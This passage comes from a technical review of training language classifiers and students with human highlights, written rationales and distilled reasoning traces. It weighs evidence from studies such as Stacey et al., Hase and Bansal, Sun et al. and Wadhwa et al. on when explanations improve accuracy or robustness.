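Individual examples often showed the opposite of the expected pattern. On the task where regularization had helped BERT most, the regularized model was 62 percentage points more accurate on the 10 percent of examples with the largest confidence drops than on the 10 percent with the smallest. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure describes how the surrounding words affect a prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

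Part of this pattern follows from the formula. Kamp and colleagues measure the model's confidence in the correct label, first on the full text and then on the highlight alone. A drop of 0.8 is possible only if the confidence on the full text was at least 0.8, which means the model's answer was right. A rise of 0.8 is possible only if that confidence was at most 0.2, so the answer was almost certainly wrong. Extreme values therefore separate correct from incorrect answers regardless of how good the highlights are. This makes the reversed pattern hard to interpret, but it doesn't make sufficiency a better guide to choosing highlights.

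On the hate-speech data, Kamp and colleagues compared the set of words that at least one annotator had marked to the smaller set that all of them had marked. The larger set mostly gave greater gains, which suggests that words that only some annotators marked can carry useful information.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the results for GPT-Neo give little reason to assume that the gains carry over to generative models. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which regularizing the attention of larger models, including Llama-2-7b, worked better than other kinds of guidance. But the loss in that study rewarded properties such as sufficiency, so the study is not direct evidence about human highlights. Generative models also require a choice that classifiers don't, because each generated word has its own attention pattern and someone has to decide which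 patterns should match the highlight.

### Telling a changed map from a changed model

A good match on the map used in training can't settle whether the model relies on the highlighted words, because the match is what training optimized. The word-removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, give a more direct check. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, answer the objection about superficial maps by making both tests part of training:

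$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The last term rewards agreement with human highlights. The sufficiency term penalizes the model if its label loss is higher on the selected words than on the full text, and the comprehensiveness term penalizes it if deleting those words doesn't raise the loss. One network selects the words, another predicts the label from them, and the two train together.

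Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compared training goals and found that matching human highlights alone gave a faithfulness score of 0.72 and a plausibility score of 0.94, on relative scales where higher is better. The word-removal terms alone gave 0.92 and 0.36, and all the terms together gave 0.88 and 0.99. Adding the word-removal terms to highlight matching therefore improved faithfulness without lowering plausibility. The researchers also report better accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. However, the faithfulness score uses the same kind of word-removal test that the loss optimizes, so a different test is needed to support it. The network that selects the words also reads the whole text, so its choice of words could itself leak the label.

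Checking with a second attribution method exposed superficial changes in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, but it can also miss a real change. In the experiment with altered punctuation, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that human highlights clearly reduced the models' dependence on the shortcut, yet the SHAP scores did not reflect this. Unchanged attribution scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has not changed, unless the same method has detected a change in a comparable model.

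Contrast sets measure whether a model's answer changes when the meaning of the text does, so they don't depend on attribution methods. The rise in consistency on IMDb from 73.9 to about 81 is among the best evidence that the penalty changes the model's behaviour usefully. It doesn't show that the highlights were responsible, because Joshi and colleagues had no random-word control and Herrewijnen and colleagues ran theirs on other test sets. If random words raised consistency by the same amount, the likely cause would be less overfitting, whereas a rise from human highlights alone would mean the model had learned something from the words people marked.

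## Human highlights and written explanations in fine-tuning

Comparing highlights with written explanations in fine-tuning requires a dataset that has both, such as *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel et al., 2018).

Each example pairs a premise, which is an image caption, with a hypothesis, which a crowdworker wrote to follow from the caption, contradict it or do neither. According to *NILE* (2020), annotators first highlighted the words that could explain the label, then wrote an explanation using those words. The same person therefore produced both, knowing the label. Each training example has one written explanation, and each development or test example has three. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) adds that the explanations' wording varies too much for reliable automatic scoring, so researchers usually grade a model's explanations by hand, 50 to 100 at a time.

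### What each annotation leaves out

| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Premise | Wet brown dog swims towards camera. |
| Hypothesis | A dog is sleeping in his bed. |
| Label | Contradiction |
| Written explanation | A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. |
| Marked words | "dog" and "swims" in the premise, "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis |

The marked words here come from matching the explanation against the two sentences, so the annotator's own highlight may differ slightly. Unlike the marks, the written explanation states that swimming and sleeping exclude each other and, by using "he", assumes that both sentences describe the same dog. Without that assumption there is no contradiction, since one dog can swim while another sleeps.

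The highlights, however, record positions. "Dog" occurs in both sentences, and the explanation mentions it once without indicating which occurrence matters. An annotator can also highlight a small word such as "no" only where it matters. A program that searches the input for the explanation's words can't do this reliably, because small words occur almost everywhere.

### Turning explanations into attention targets

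Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used this kind of matching in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. Most earlier attempts to improve accuracy with e-SNLI's written explanations had failed, including two by Camburu and colleagues. Those attempts had models generate the explanations. Stacey and colleagues instead turned each explanation into a target for BERT's attention:

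$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}, \qquad L = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{hi} - d_i)^2$$

Here eᵢ is 1 if token i belongs to a word in the explanation and 0 otherwise, and a_hi is the attention from the position the classifier reads to token i in head h of the last layer. In the dog example, four tokens match, so each gets a target of 0.25. The matching ignores common function words, but targets built from highlights in the same way include any function words the annotator marked.

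Attention heads have different functions, so Stacey and colleagues tried the penalty on each head separately. Applying it to the three heads that benefited most worked better than applying it to all heads. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs for the first two columns.

| Test set | Labels only | Explanation targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
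| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | – |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | – |

SNLI-hard contains the test examples that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. HANS contains pairs on which shortcuts based on sentence structure fail, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to cause model errors. The gains are small but reliable except on HANS, where the gain was not significant after a correction for testing seven datasets.

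For the last column, Stacey and colleagues moved each target to random positions within the same sentence. These targets did worse than no targets, so the benefit doesn't come from regularizing attention in general. In the BERT experiments of Herrewijnen and colleagues, however, random words often helped as much as human highlights. Most of those experiments used far fewer examples, which gives a penalty more room to help by preventing overfitting.

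Stacey and colleagues suggest that the penalty may help more on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading, because it shifts attention to the premise. Without a penalty, only about 23 percent of the last layer's attention went to the premise and the separator after it, compared with 51 percent when the penalty was applied to all twelve heads. But shuffling the targets within each sentence leaves the premise's share of the target unchanged, and accuracy still fell. Attending more to the premise is therefore not enough unless the attention goes to the right words.

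There is some evidence that the change extended below the layer the penalty acted on. In the layer below, the premise's share of attention rose from 31 to 55 percent when the penalty applied to three heads. In the sentiment experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, the highlighted words gained attention only in the last layer. The two findings are not quite comparable, because the first measures attention to a whole sentence and the second to particular words.

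### Highlights against matched words

Stacey and colleagues also compared the sources of the targets. On the SNLI development set, accuracy was 89.89 percent with labels only, 90.35 with words from the written explanations, 90.41 with highlights, and 90.46 with the average of the two targets. (For pairs with highlights only in the hypothesis, the combined version used the written explanation alone, so that the model would attend to both sentences.)

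Highlights therefore scored 0.06 points higher, or about 6 of the 9,842 development examples. This difference is too small to rank the two sources, because each figure averages five runs and the labels-only score was 0.16 points higher in the main experiment, which had 25 runs. Stacey and colleagues did not report this comparison for any out-of-domain test.

One should also expect a tie, because the explanations reused the highlighted words and the matching step discarded everything else. It reduced "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" to three words, dropping "cannot". So the experiment compares two ways of finding important words, and the model never received the part of the explanation that a highlight can't express.

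### Explanations as inputs, targets and priors

Hase and Bansal (2021) set out the other options in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* They describe training as a search for the most probable weights θ, given inputs X and targets Y:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

An explanation can enter this formula in three places. It can be part of X, the model's input, or part of Y, the output the model must produce. It can also shape the prior, p(θ), which makes some weights more probable than others before the labels are taken into account. Explanation regularization uses explanations in this third way.

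The same information can sometimes fill more than one role. Suppose the effect of x₁ on y depends on a yes-or-no feature x₂. A researcher can give the model x₂ as a second input or use x₂ to set the weight on x₁, and the two models can make identical predictions. Hase and Bansal argue that this is why researchers have had some success with explanations in different roles.

They chose to use explanations as inputs, which raises the problem of leakage. A written explanation of an e-SNLI label tends to reveal it through its phrasing. One that begins "Just because it is a person" and goes on to say that this "does not mean it is a child" can only belong to a neutral pair. If the model read the explanation of the very example it had to label, a person would in effect have done the labelling. So Hase and Bansal had the model retrieve explanations of other training examples:

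$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x)$$

The retriever scores each stored explanation e by how well it fits the input x. The classifier then makes a prediction with each of the k highest-scoring explanations, or sets of explanations. The final prediction is the sum of these predictions, weighted by the retriever's scores.

### When retrieved explanations help

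Hase and Bansal first tested the method on an artificial task in which each input is a sequence of 20 integers. The first integer is an index that stands for two pairs of numbers, and the second indicates which pair to compare. For example, 962 stands for (80, 40) and (17, 27), so the label of a sequence that begins with 962 and 1 depends on whether it contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation lists the index and both pairs. The training set had ten sequences for each of 500 indices, or 5,000 in total.

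Retrieval raised accuracy by about 37 points, to more than 98 percent. A model with ten times as many training sequences but no explanations reached 87 percent. Explanations helped much more than extra labels here because they supplied a rule that was very hard to infer from a few examples.

The result depended on finding the right explanation. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the inputs, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 54.7 percent, close to guessing. They also tested whether explanations could steer a model away from a misleading cue. In one version, the two pairs always gave the same answer in the training data, and the model had to learn which one caused the label. Explanations didn't help, even when they listed only the correct pair, because the model couldn't learn from the training data that they showed which feature mattered. Accuracy stayed around 75 percent, which a model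 can reach by answering 1 whenever either pair meets the condition.

Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from retrieval on real data. They tested e-SNLI and two relation-extraction datasets, SemEval and TACRED, and the changes ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points across nine combinations of dataset and training size. The SemEval and TACRED results are a weak test of explanations, because only 203 of SemEval's 7,016 training examples and 169 of TACRED's 68,124 had one.

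Every e-SNLI training example has an explanation, so the test there was fairer. With the full training set, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of 0.79 points. That margin is too wide to detect a gain as small as the 0.4 points that Stacey and colleagues later found with 25 runs. The result rules out a large benefit from retrieving e-SNLI explanations, but not a small one. A large benefit was also unlikely, because an explanation written for one pair, such as "Not all babies are blonde", is little help with a pair about a dog.

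These results don't show that highlights work better than free text, because Hase and Bansal never compared the two. They come closest in a review of earlier work, where they note that training models to produce written explanations had made no difference and that the evidence for attention weights was more favourable. But those weights, from experiments by Pruthi and colleagues on other tasks, were a teacher model's attributions rather than words that people had marked.

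### Leakage in rationales for common-sense questions

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest published gains. It studies two sets of human rationales, CoS-E and ECQA, which explain the answers to the same five-option common-sense questions. The ECQA rationales are longer and also give reasons for rejecting the wrong options.

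Rationales in both CoS-E and ECQA often give the answer away. When Sun and colleagues showed people the rationale and the answer options but not the question, people picked the right answer 43 percent of the time with CoS-E and 78 percent with ECQA. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one CoS-E rationale is just "discount shop retail shop". Others contain no useful information, such as "This word is most relevant".

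To separate leakage from useful knowledge, one of Sun and colleagues' team sorted all 1,221 rationales in the CoS-E development set into four groups, and three others checked a sample of 100. The team then fine-tuned T5-base, a model that turns one text into another, with rationales added to the input of 5 percent of its training examples. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of a model trained without rationales. Both models received the human rationale with each test question.

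| What the test rationale contains | Questions | Trained without rationales | Trained with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.7 | 59.9 |
| Background knowledge and a leak | 82 | 46.3 | 87.4 |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0 | 54.7 |
| A leak only | 547 | 46.8 | 89.0 |

The 47.22 percent improvement for CoS-E reported in the paper's abstract comes from the first row. It is a relative gain, since accuracy rose by 19.2 points from 40.7 percent. On 59 questions, that is about 11 more correct answers.

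The baseline also makes the gain look larger. Sun and colleagues describe 40.7 as the score without rationales, but according to their results table, that model's test inputs did include rationales, which lowered its accuracy. Without them, the same model scored 57.0 on the full set. In the third row of the table, rationales with neither knowledge nor a leak still raised accuracy by almost 9 points, which shows how much a model can gain simply by getting used to the extra text.

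The abstract's other figure, 57.14 percent for ECQA, is also a relative gain, as accuracy rose 31.4 points, from 54.95 to 86.35 percent. The control for leakage was weaker for ECQA. Its rationales always discuss the correct option first, so a model can learn to pick whichever option the rationale mentions first. Sun and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the sentences, but they kept all the test questions, including those whose rationales named the answer. Annotators judged that 83 percent of a sample of 120 ECQA rationales named the answer.

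A cleaner test used QuaRTz, where each question comes with a general statement that doesn't reveal the answer. For a question about whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks, the statement concerns the weight of denser substances. T5 scored 70.9 percent without statements in training or testing. It scored 67.9 percent when 5 percent of the training examples and all of the test questions had statements, and 81.5 percent when every example had one. General knowledge that doesn't leak the answer can therefore help, though providing it for 5 percent of the training examples was not enough in this case.

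In all these tests, a person has written a rationale for each question. When Sun and colleagues withheld the rationales at test time, the models that had learned to use them did worse than the one trained without them. Accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 57.0 percent to about 54 percent when 5 percent of training examples had rationales. When all of them did, it fell to 48 percent with CoS-E and 38 percent with ECQA.

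Chan and colleagues found the same on a set of science exam questions. T5-base scored 57.9 percent with labels only and 53.7 when it was given human rationales in training but not at test time. Their teacher-student method, KNIFE, raised the score to 61.5. With rationales from the wrong questions, KNIFE scored 59.1, so about two thirds of its gain over labels only depended on the rationales' content.

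The quality of the rationales also mattered. Adding more ECQA rationales to the training data raised accuracy from 59 to 67 percent even when the test rationales came from CoS-E, but adding more CoS-E rationales did not help on ECQA. Sun and colleagues also had T5 write rationales. People found background knowledge in 42 percent of its ECQA-style rationales, compared with 63 percent of the human ones. Models given T5's rationales at test time scored at most 47 percent, compared with 57.0 percent without any, because rationales that point to a wrong answer do harm.

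### Training a model to write its reasons

A model trained with the rationale as target text doesn't need one at test time. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) studied whether models that learn to give human reasons rely less on spurious cues, which are features that just happen to predict the label in the training data. (This is a different Ross from the one who wrote *Right for the Right Reasons*.) In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" is strongly associated with contradiction, as in the dog example.

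Ross and colleagues trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, to write the label and then the rationale. They measured reliance on cues with HANS, with pairs that people had edited to change the label, and with two subsets of the SNLI test set. One subset contains the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the other contains 333 examples in which the statistical cues point to the wrong label.

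Writing rationales often helped when there was little training data. The table shows results for BART-large with 1,000 training examples, in percentage points of accuracy. The last column is a control that pairs each example with a rationale from a different example.

| Test set | Labels only | Change with rationales | Change with shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
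| Edited pairs | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hypothesis-only classifier fails | 73.7 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Cues point to the wrong label | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The content of the rationales clearly made a difference except on HANS, where the model performed at chance. The extra text alone didn't help.

With more data, the benefit often disappeared or became a loss. On the examples with misleading cues, BART-base gained 1.4 points with 1,000 training examples but lost 4.5 with 10,000 and 2.8 with 100,000. GPT2-medium gained 3.6 points with 1,000 examples and lost 1.4 with 50,000. T5-base lost accuracy at every training set size from 2,500 examples up. Within each model family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less.

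Ross and colleagues offer partial reasons for this variation. T5 was pretrained differently from the other two model families, though they can't say why that would matter. The effects were less consistent on the second task, common-sense questions with ECQA rationales. They attribute this to the training set having only 43 detectable cues, compared with 3,496 in SNLI, which left less for rationales to correct. They don't explain why more data should make rationales harmful. One possibility is that a small training set doesn't settle which features the model learns to use, so a rationale can still influence this, while in a large one the cues are so reliable that a rationale has no effect. That would explain why the benefit shrinks to zero with more data, but not why rationales become harmful.

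The kind of rationale also mattered. With 1,000 common-sense questions, reasons for the correct answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points. Reasons against the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1, and a mixture of both lowered it by 2.3. The harmful rationales were about twice as long on average, so Ross and colleagues cut them to a maximum of 96 tokens, but they still lowered accuracy. However, these rationales averaged only about 60 tokens before the cut, so the limit shortened just the longest ones, and length could still explain part of the difference.

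### Which comparisons hold information constant

Only Stacey and colleagues directly compared human highlights with written explanations. They used the same examples, annotators and loss for both. After the matching step, the highlights and explanations contained nearly the same amount of information.

The other studies compare written explanations with labels alone, so the explained examples contain more information by design. Ross and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both used shuffled rationales, which test whether a rationale's content matters, but not whether a highlight of the same example would have worked as well.

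Results on SNLI-hard allow a rough comparison between using e-SNLI annotations as attention targets and using them as target text. Attention targets raised BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points with the full training set of about 550,000 examples. Training to write rationales, with 100,000 examples, did not clearly help any of the six models, and it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for T5-base and 1.2 for GPT2-large. These results favour the attention penalty over target text when data is plentiful. They are weak evidence for highlights in particular, since attention targets from the written explanations did about as well.

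All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the evidence is mixed on how the effects change in stronger models. When Stacey and colleagues replaced BERT with the more accurate DeBERTa, the gain on SNLI fell from 0.4 to 0.1 points. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, larger models of the same family usually benefited more from rationales.

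## Distillation: whole rationales or only their most influential words

In distillation, a small student model ordinarily learns to imitate only the answers of a large teacher model. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups had the teacher write rationales as well and trained the student on both, which avoids the cost of human rationales. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, prompted the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to write a chain of thought and an answer for each training question, then trained T5 students to produce both, with the same kind of two-part loss as Hong and Roth's students. A prefix on the input determines whether the student gives the label or writes the rationale, so it can give the label alone at test time.

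A T5 model with 220 million parameters, trained this way on an eighth of e-SNLI, did better than the same model trained on the whole dataset with labels alone. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters, trained on 80 percent of the data, beat the prompted PaLM.

A rationale gives a student model several things, including facts, an order of steps, grammatical sentences and extra text to learn from. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tried to find out which of these improve the student's performance.

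### Reasons before or after the answer

The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each training question with the correct answer and explained that answer, so its explanations are post-hoc rationales. The students were Phi-1.5, Gemma-2B and the largest version of GPT-2. All three datasets were multiple choice. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. OpenbookQA covers elementary science and has four options per question. QuaRel covers physical comparisons, such as whether sand or a parking lot resists a car more, and has two options per question.

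The table shows GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA in percent, followed by the average over all nine combinations of student and dataset, calculated from the published figures.

| What the student learns to write | GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11 | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.20 | 69.9 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.92 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.56 | 32.7 |
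| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.56 | 72.0 |
| Label, then 15 most influential words | 71.30 | 74.2 |
| Label, then the same 15 words, shuffled | 71.24 | 73.8 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.81 | 64.8 |

Putting the rationale after the label worked better than putting it before in all nine combinations. A student trained this way gives its answer before it generates the rationale, so a user can stop generation after the label. As with Pruthi and colleagues' multitask students, any gain from the rationale must come through the shared weights. Predicting the rationale may require the student to pick up the relevant relations while it processes the question, which would also help it predict the label.

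Wadhwa and colleagues also used a tool that reads off GPT-2's provisional prediction at each layer, testing only questions that all three versions of the model had answered correctly. In most cases, the version trained with rationales after the label gave the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. With rationales before the label, this took until layer 39, and with no rationales, until layer 44. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't show which part of the rationale is responsible.

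The comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning before answering than it seems. Every sample rationale in the teacher's prompts opens with a phrase such as "The answer is B because". If the teacher copied that opening, a student that writes the rationale before the label still names its answer in the first few words. Neither version of the student would then reason before answering, so the experiment couldn't show how well a student would do if it did.

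### Shuffling and masking the words

Shuffling the words of each rationale had opposite effects depending on whether the rationale came before or after the label. When it came before, the three students scored 32.9, 45.3 and 20.5 percent on QuaRel, where guessing gives 50 percent, so they must often have failed to give either of the two answers. Something similar happened when Wadhwa and colleagues replaced random words with a mask symbol. With heavy masking, students wrote long strings of mask symbols before the label and often ran out of space. The low scores therefore probably reflect students that never reached an answer as well as students that reasoned badly.

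When the rationale came after the label, shuffling its words lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, about a seventh of what the rationales had added. Wadhwa and colleagues describe this as almost no effect, but accuracy fell in all nine combinations. The shuffling may also have been mild. The one shuffled rationale they print is nearly the original in reverse order, which leaves most neighbouring words next to each other.

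Masking gave similar results. When the rationale came after the label, students still did better than with labels alone until more than about 60 percent of the rationale's words were masked. When the rationale came before the label, masking 60 percent of the words was enough to make GPT-2 do worse than with no rationale.

As a further control, Wadhwa and colleagues put a fixed number of meaningless filler tokens before the label to test whether the extra text helps merely by giving the model more steps of computation. GPT-2's performance improved with up to about 11 filler tokens, sometimes substantially, then levelled off and declined. It never did as well as with real rationales. This control applies only to text placed before the label.

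### The fifteen most influential words

Wadhwa and colleagues then applied a feature attribution method to the rationales. They took a GPT-2 trained to write the rationale before the label and used integrated gradients to score how much each rationale token contributed to the label. Rationales averaged 36 tokens, of which they kept the 15 with the highest scores. One QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. The teacher's rationale is that bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds, which could help them throw faster. The selected tokens include the answer letter and "body", "builders", "more", "strength", "throw", "baseball" and "faster".

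Students trained to write the label followed by only the most influential words of a rationale did about as well as students trained on whole rationales. They scored higher in seven of the nine combinations and by 1.0 point on average, but this difference is too small to show that shorter rationales are better. OpenbookQA and QuaRel have only about 500 test questions each, so chance can easily move a score by 2 points, and Wadhwa and colleagues report no variation between runs. Their OpenbookQA figures also don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers (70.26 percent of 500 is 351.3), so it is unclear how they calculated them.

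Words chosen by people helped less than words selected with integrated gradients. Crowdworkers marked the smallest set of words, 15 at most, that they thought necessary to answer each QuaRel question. Averaged over the three students, accuracy was 69.8 with labels only, 73.4 with the human selection and 77.7 with integrated gradients. However, judging from the overlap figures published by Wadhwa and colleagues, people marked roughly a fifth fewer words, as one would expect when they were asked for a minimal set. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the task to annotators differently might have changed the result.

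The experiment did not test 15 words drawn at random from the same rationale, or all its content words and nothing else. The pitcher example suggests that either might work nearly as well as the selected words, since the attribution method mostly removed words like "the", "than" and "which". The closest substitute is the masking test, where randomly masking 60 percent of a rationale left about 15 words, which still gave some benefit.

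The scores may also have measured little. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that models predict the answer almost perfectly once they have their reasoning in front of them, because the reasoning has usually stated it already. In four models, the remaining error was so small that attributing the answer gave hardly any signal. GPT-2 had the same problem whenever a rationale opened with the answer letter. It could get the label right by copying the letter, and the scores of the other words would then be weak evidence of which facts support the answer.

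### Where the useful information came from

The word "strength" is not in the question about the pitcher, so no attribution over the question could have picked it out. Mistral supplied the word in its rationale, and it connects bodybuilders to fast throws. The attribution method then shortened that rationale, so this example was not a comparison between the two.

The control with similar words supports this reading. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 15 nearest neighbours of each label in Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. Students trained on these words did no better than students trained on labels alone, so writing 15 extra words is not enough, and the words also have to be relevant to the particular question. Ross and colleagues had found much the same on e-SNLI, where rationales taken from other examples mostly lowered accuracy.

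Other experiments applied attribution to the input instead. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation*, Ballout and colleagues (2024) give a student the tokens that contribute most to the teacher's output as a rationale. Hong and Roth's students gained almost nothing from writing attributions of this kind, which only repeated the passage, whereas Mistral's rationales contained facts that the questions left out.

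For short common-sense questions, then, a student model that answers before giving its reasons can do nearly as well without the order and grammar of its teacher's reasons, but it still needs the teacher's knowledge. One association, such as that between bodybuilders and strength, may be enough to answer such a question. In arithmetic, however, the order matters. One solution to a school problem multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, then 12 by 3/2 to get 18. When the numbers are shuffled, they no longer show that the 12 in the second step is the result of the first.

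### Training on irrelevant or incorrect reasoning

Current reasoning models write long chains of thought (often called reasoning traces) before the answer, so the relevant 2024 result is the collapse when shuffled rationales came before the label. In the closest recent parallel, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems whose every step a program can check. Training problems needed up to 15 operations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

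| Trace before the answer | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 (harder than training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| Entirely shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Entirely shuffled traces were worse than no traces, which agrees with the 2024 result. Light shuffling did no harm, even though none of the traces the model then wrote was a valid derivation. This is less surprising given that the shuffled block still contained the right names and values and the sentences after it were intact. The model could do most of the computation in those later steps.

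A model trained on swapped traces, which are well formed but belong to another problem, scored 81.7 percent. A model trained with no trace scored 87.6 percent, so an irrelevant trace was slightly worse than none. Most of the first model's correct answers were on short problems. On the harder ones, it did little better than the 15 percent it could get by always answering zero.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Beyond Semantics*, where they trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. The correct traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm. On the type of maze used in training, accuracy was 10.0 percent without traces, 79.9 percent with correct traces and 83.3 percent with traces from other mazes. For models trained on a second type of maze, with loops, accuracy was 56.2 percent with correct traces and 89.1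 percent with traces from other mazes. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, gave largely consistent results.

As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy first fell and then rose again. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. That would explain why a student can cope with an orderly trace about the wrong maze but not with a random jumble. It doesn't explain why swapped traces failed on iGSM, where they were just as orderly. The reason may be that the answer to a maze is itself a series of moves. A trace about another maze still shows how cells connect, which the model can use for each move as it writes the path. An iGSM answer is a single number, with no room for further steps.

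Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, and this changes the results again. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic errors into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through to the end. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on these solutions and then rewarded it for correct final answers. Accuracy here is the share of questions the model got right in at least one of two attempts.

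After fine-tuning alone, models trained on correct solutions scored 43.6 percent, while those trained only on corrupted solutions scored 13.8 percent, averaged over the types of corruption. Reinforcement learning then brought both groups to about 60 percent, but it reached only 35.0 percent without any fine-tuning. Even eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, were enough to bring the final score to 69.3 percent. Misra and colleagues infer that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning.

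The evidence that form matters is good, but the exact ranking is less reliable. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9 percent, 8 points below examples with wrong sums. Wrong sums should not be more useful than correct ones, so the gap suggests that results vary a lot from run to run. The recovery also depended on correct answers, because the rewards came from the full, uncorrupted training set. A student that learns only by distillation has no such correction and ends up near 13.8 percent.

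Wording may matter in a way the 2024 experiments didn't test. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong final answers can improve a student's reasoning more than correct traces written by people. The proposed reason is that model-written text is closer to what the student would produce itself. Having a model paraphrase the human solutions also helped. Clarity to human readers seems to matter little. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which students trained on the long, meandering traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate, although people rated those traces the least interpretable.

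### Choosing which reasoning tokens to train on

Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, so there is a practical reason to keep only the useful ones. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, do this by deletion. Their method tries removing each token of a trace in turn and computes

$$\log P(R_K, A \mid Q)$$

where Q is the question, A the answer and R_K the reasoning tokens that remain. It deletes the token whose removal leaves this value highest, then starts again with the shorter trace. Unlike a single round of occlusion, this takes account of what is already gone. It is also slow. Cutting a trace from 200 tokens to 100 takes 15,050 evaluations (200 + 199 + … + 101).

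On GSM8K, pruning mostly kept equations and mathematical symbols and removed pronouns and other referring words early. At every length tested, students trained on the shortened traces did better than when tokens were chosen in any of four other ways, including one that treated all tokens as equally important. The choice of tokens therefore matters when the student reasons before answering. But accuracy rose steadily as more of the trace remained, so the deleted words were useful too. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, students that answered first did no worse when more than half of each rationale was removed.

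The effect of deleting tokens on accuracy also depends on the student model. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports results for a compression method that keeps between 35 and 90 percent of the tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 66.2 and 68.1 percent on mathematics with the compressed traces, compared with 67.1 percent with the original traces. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 48.9 and 50.8 percent, compared with 53.1 percent.

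Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, avoid deletion altogether. The student reads the full trace during training, but the loss counts only the tokens in selected segments. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and use integrated gradients to score how much each token contributes to the correct answer. For a segment S of N tokens, they calculate

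$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_{n \in S} |\mathrm{IG}_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_{n \in S} \mathrm{IG}_n\right|}{\sum_{n \in S} |\mathrm{IG}_n|}$$

If four tokens score 3, −1, 2 and −2, the strength is 8/2 = 4 and the consistency is 2/8 = 0.25. The method keeps the strongest segments, up to 70 percent of the total strength, and drops any with a consistency above 0.8, which leaves about 45 percent of the tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that a segment whose scores all have the same sign tends to be a superficial restatement or a serious mistake, while mixed signs suggest that the model is weighing possibilities.

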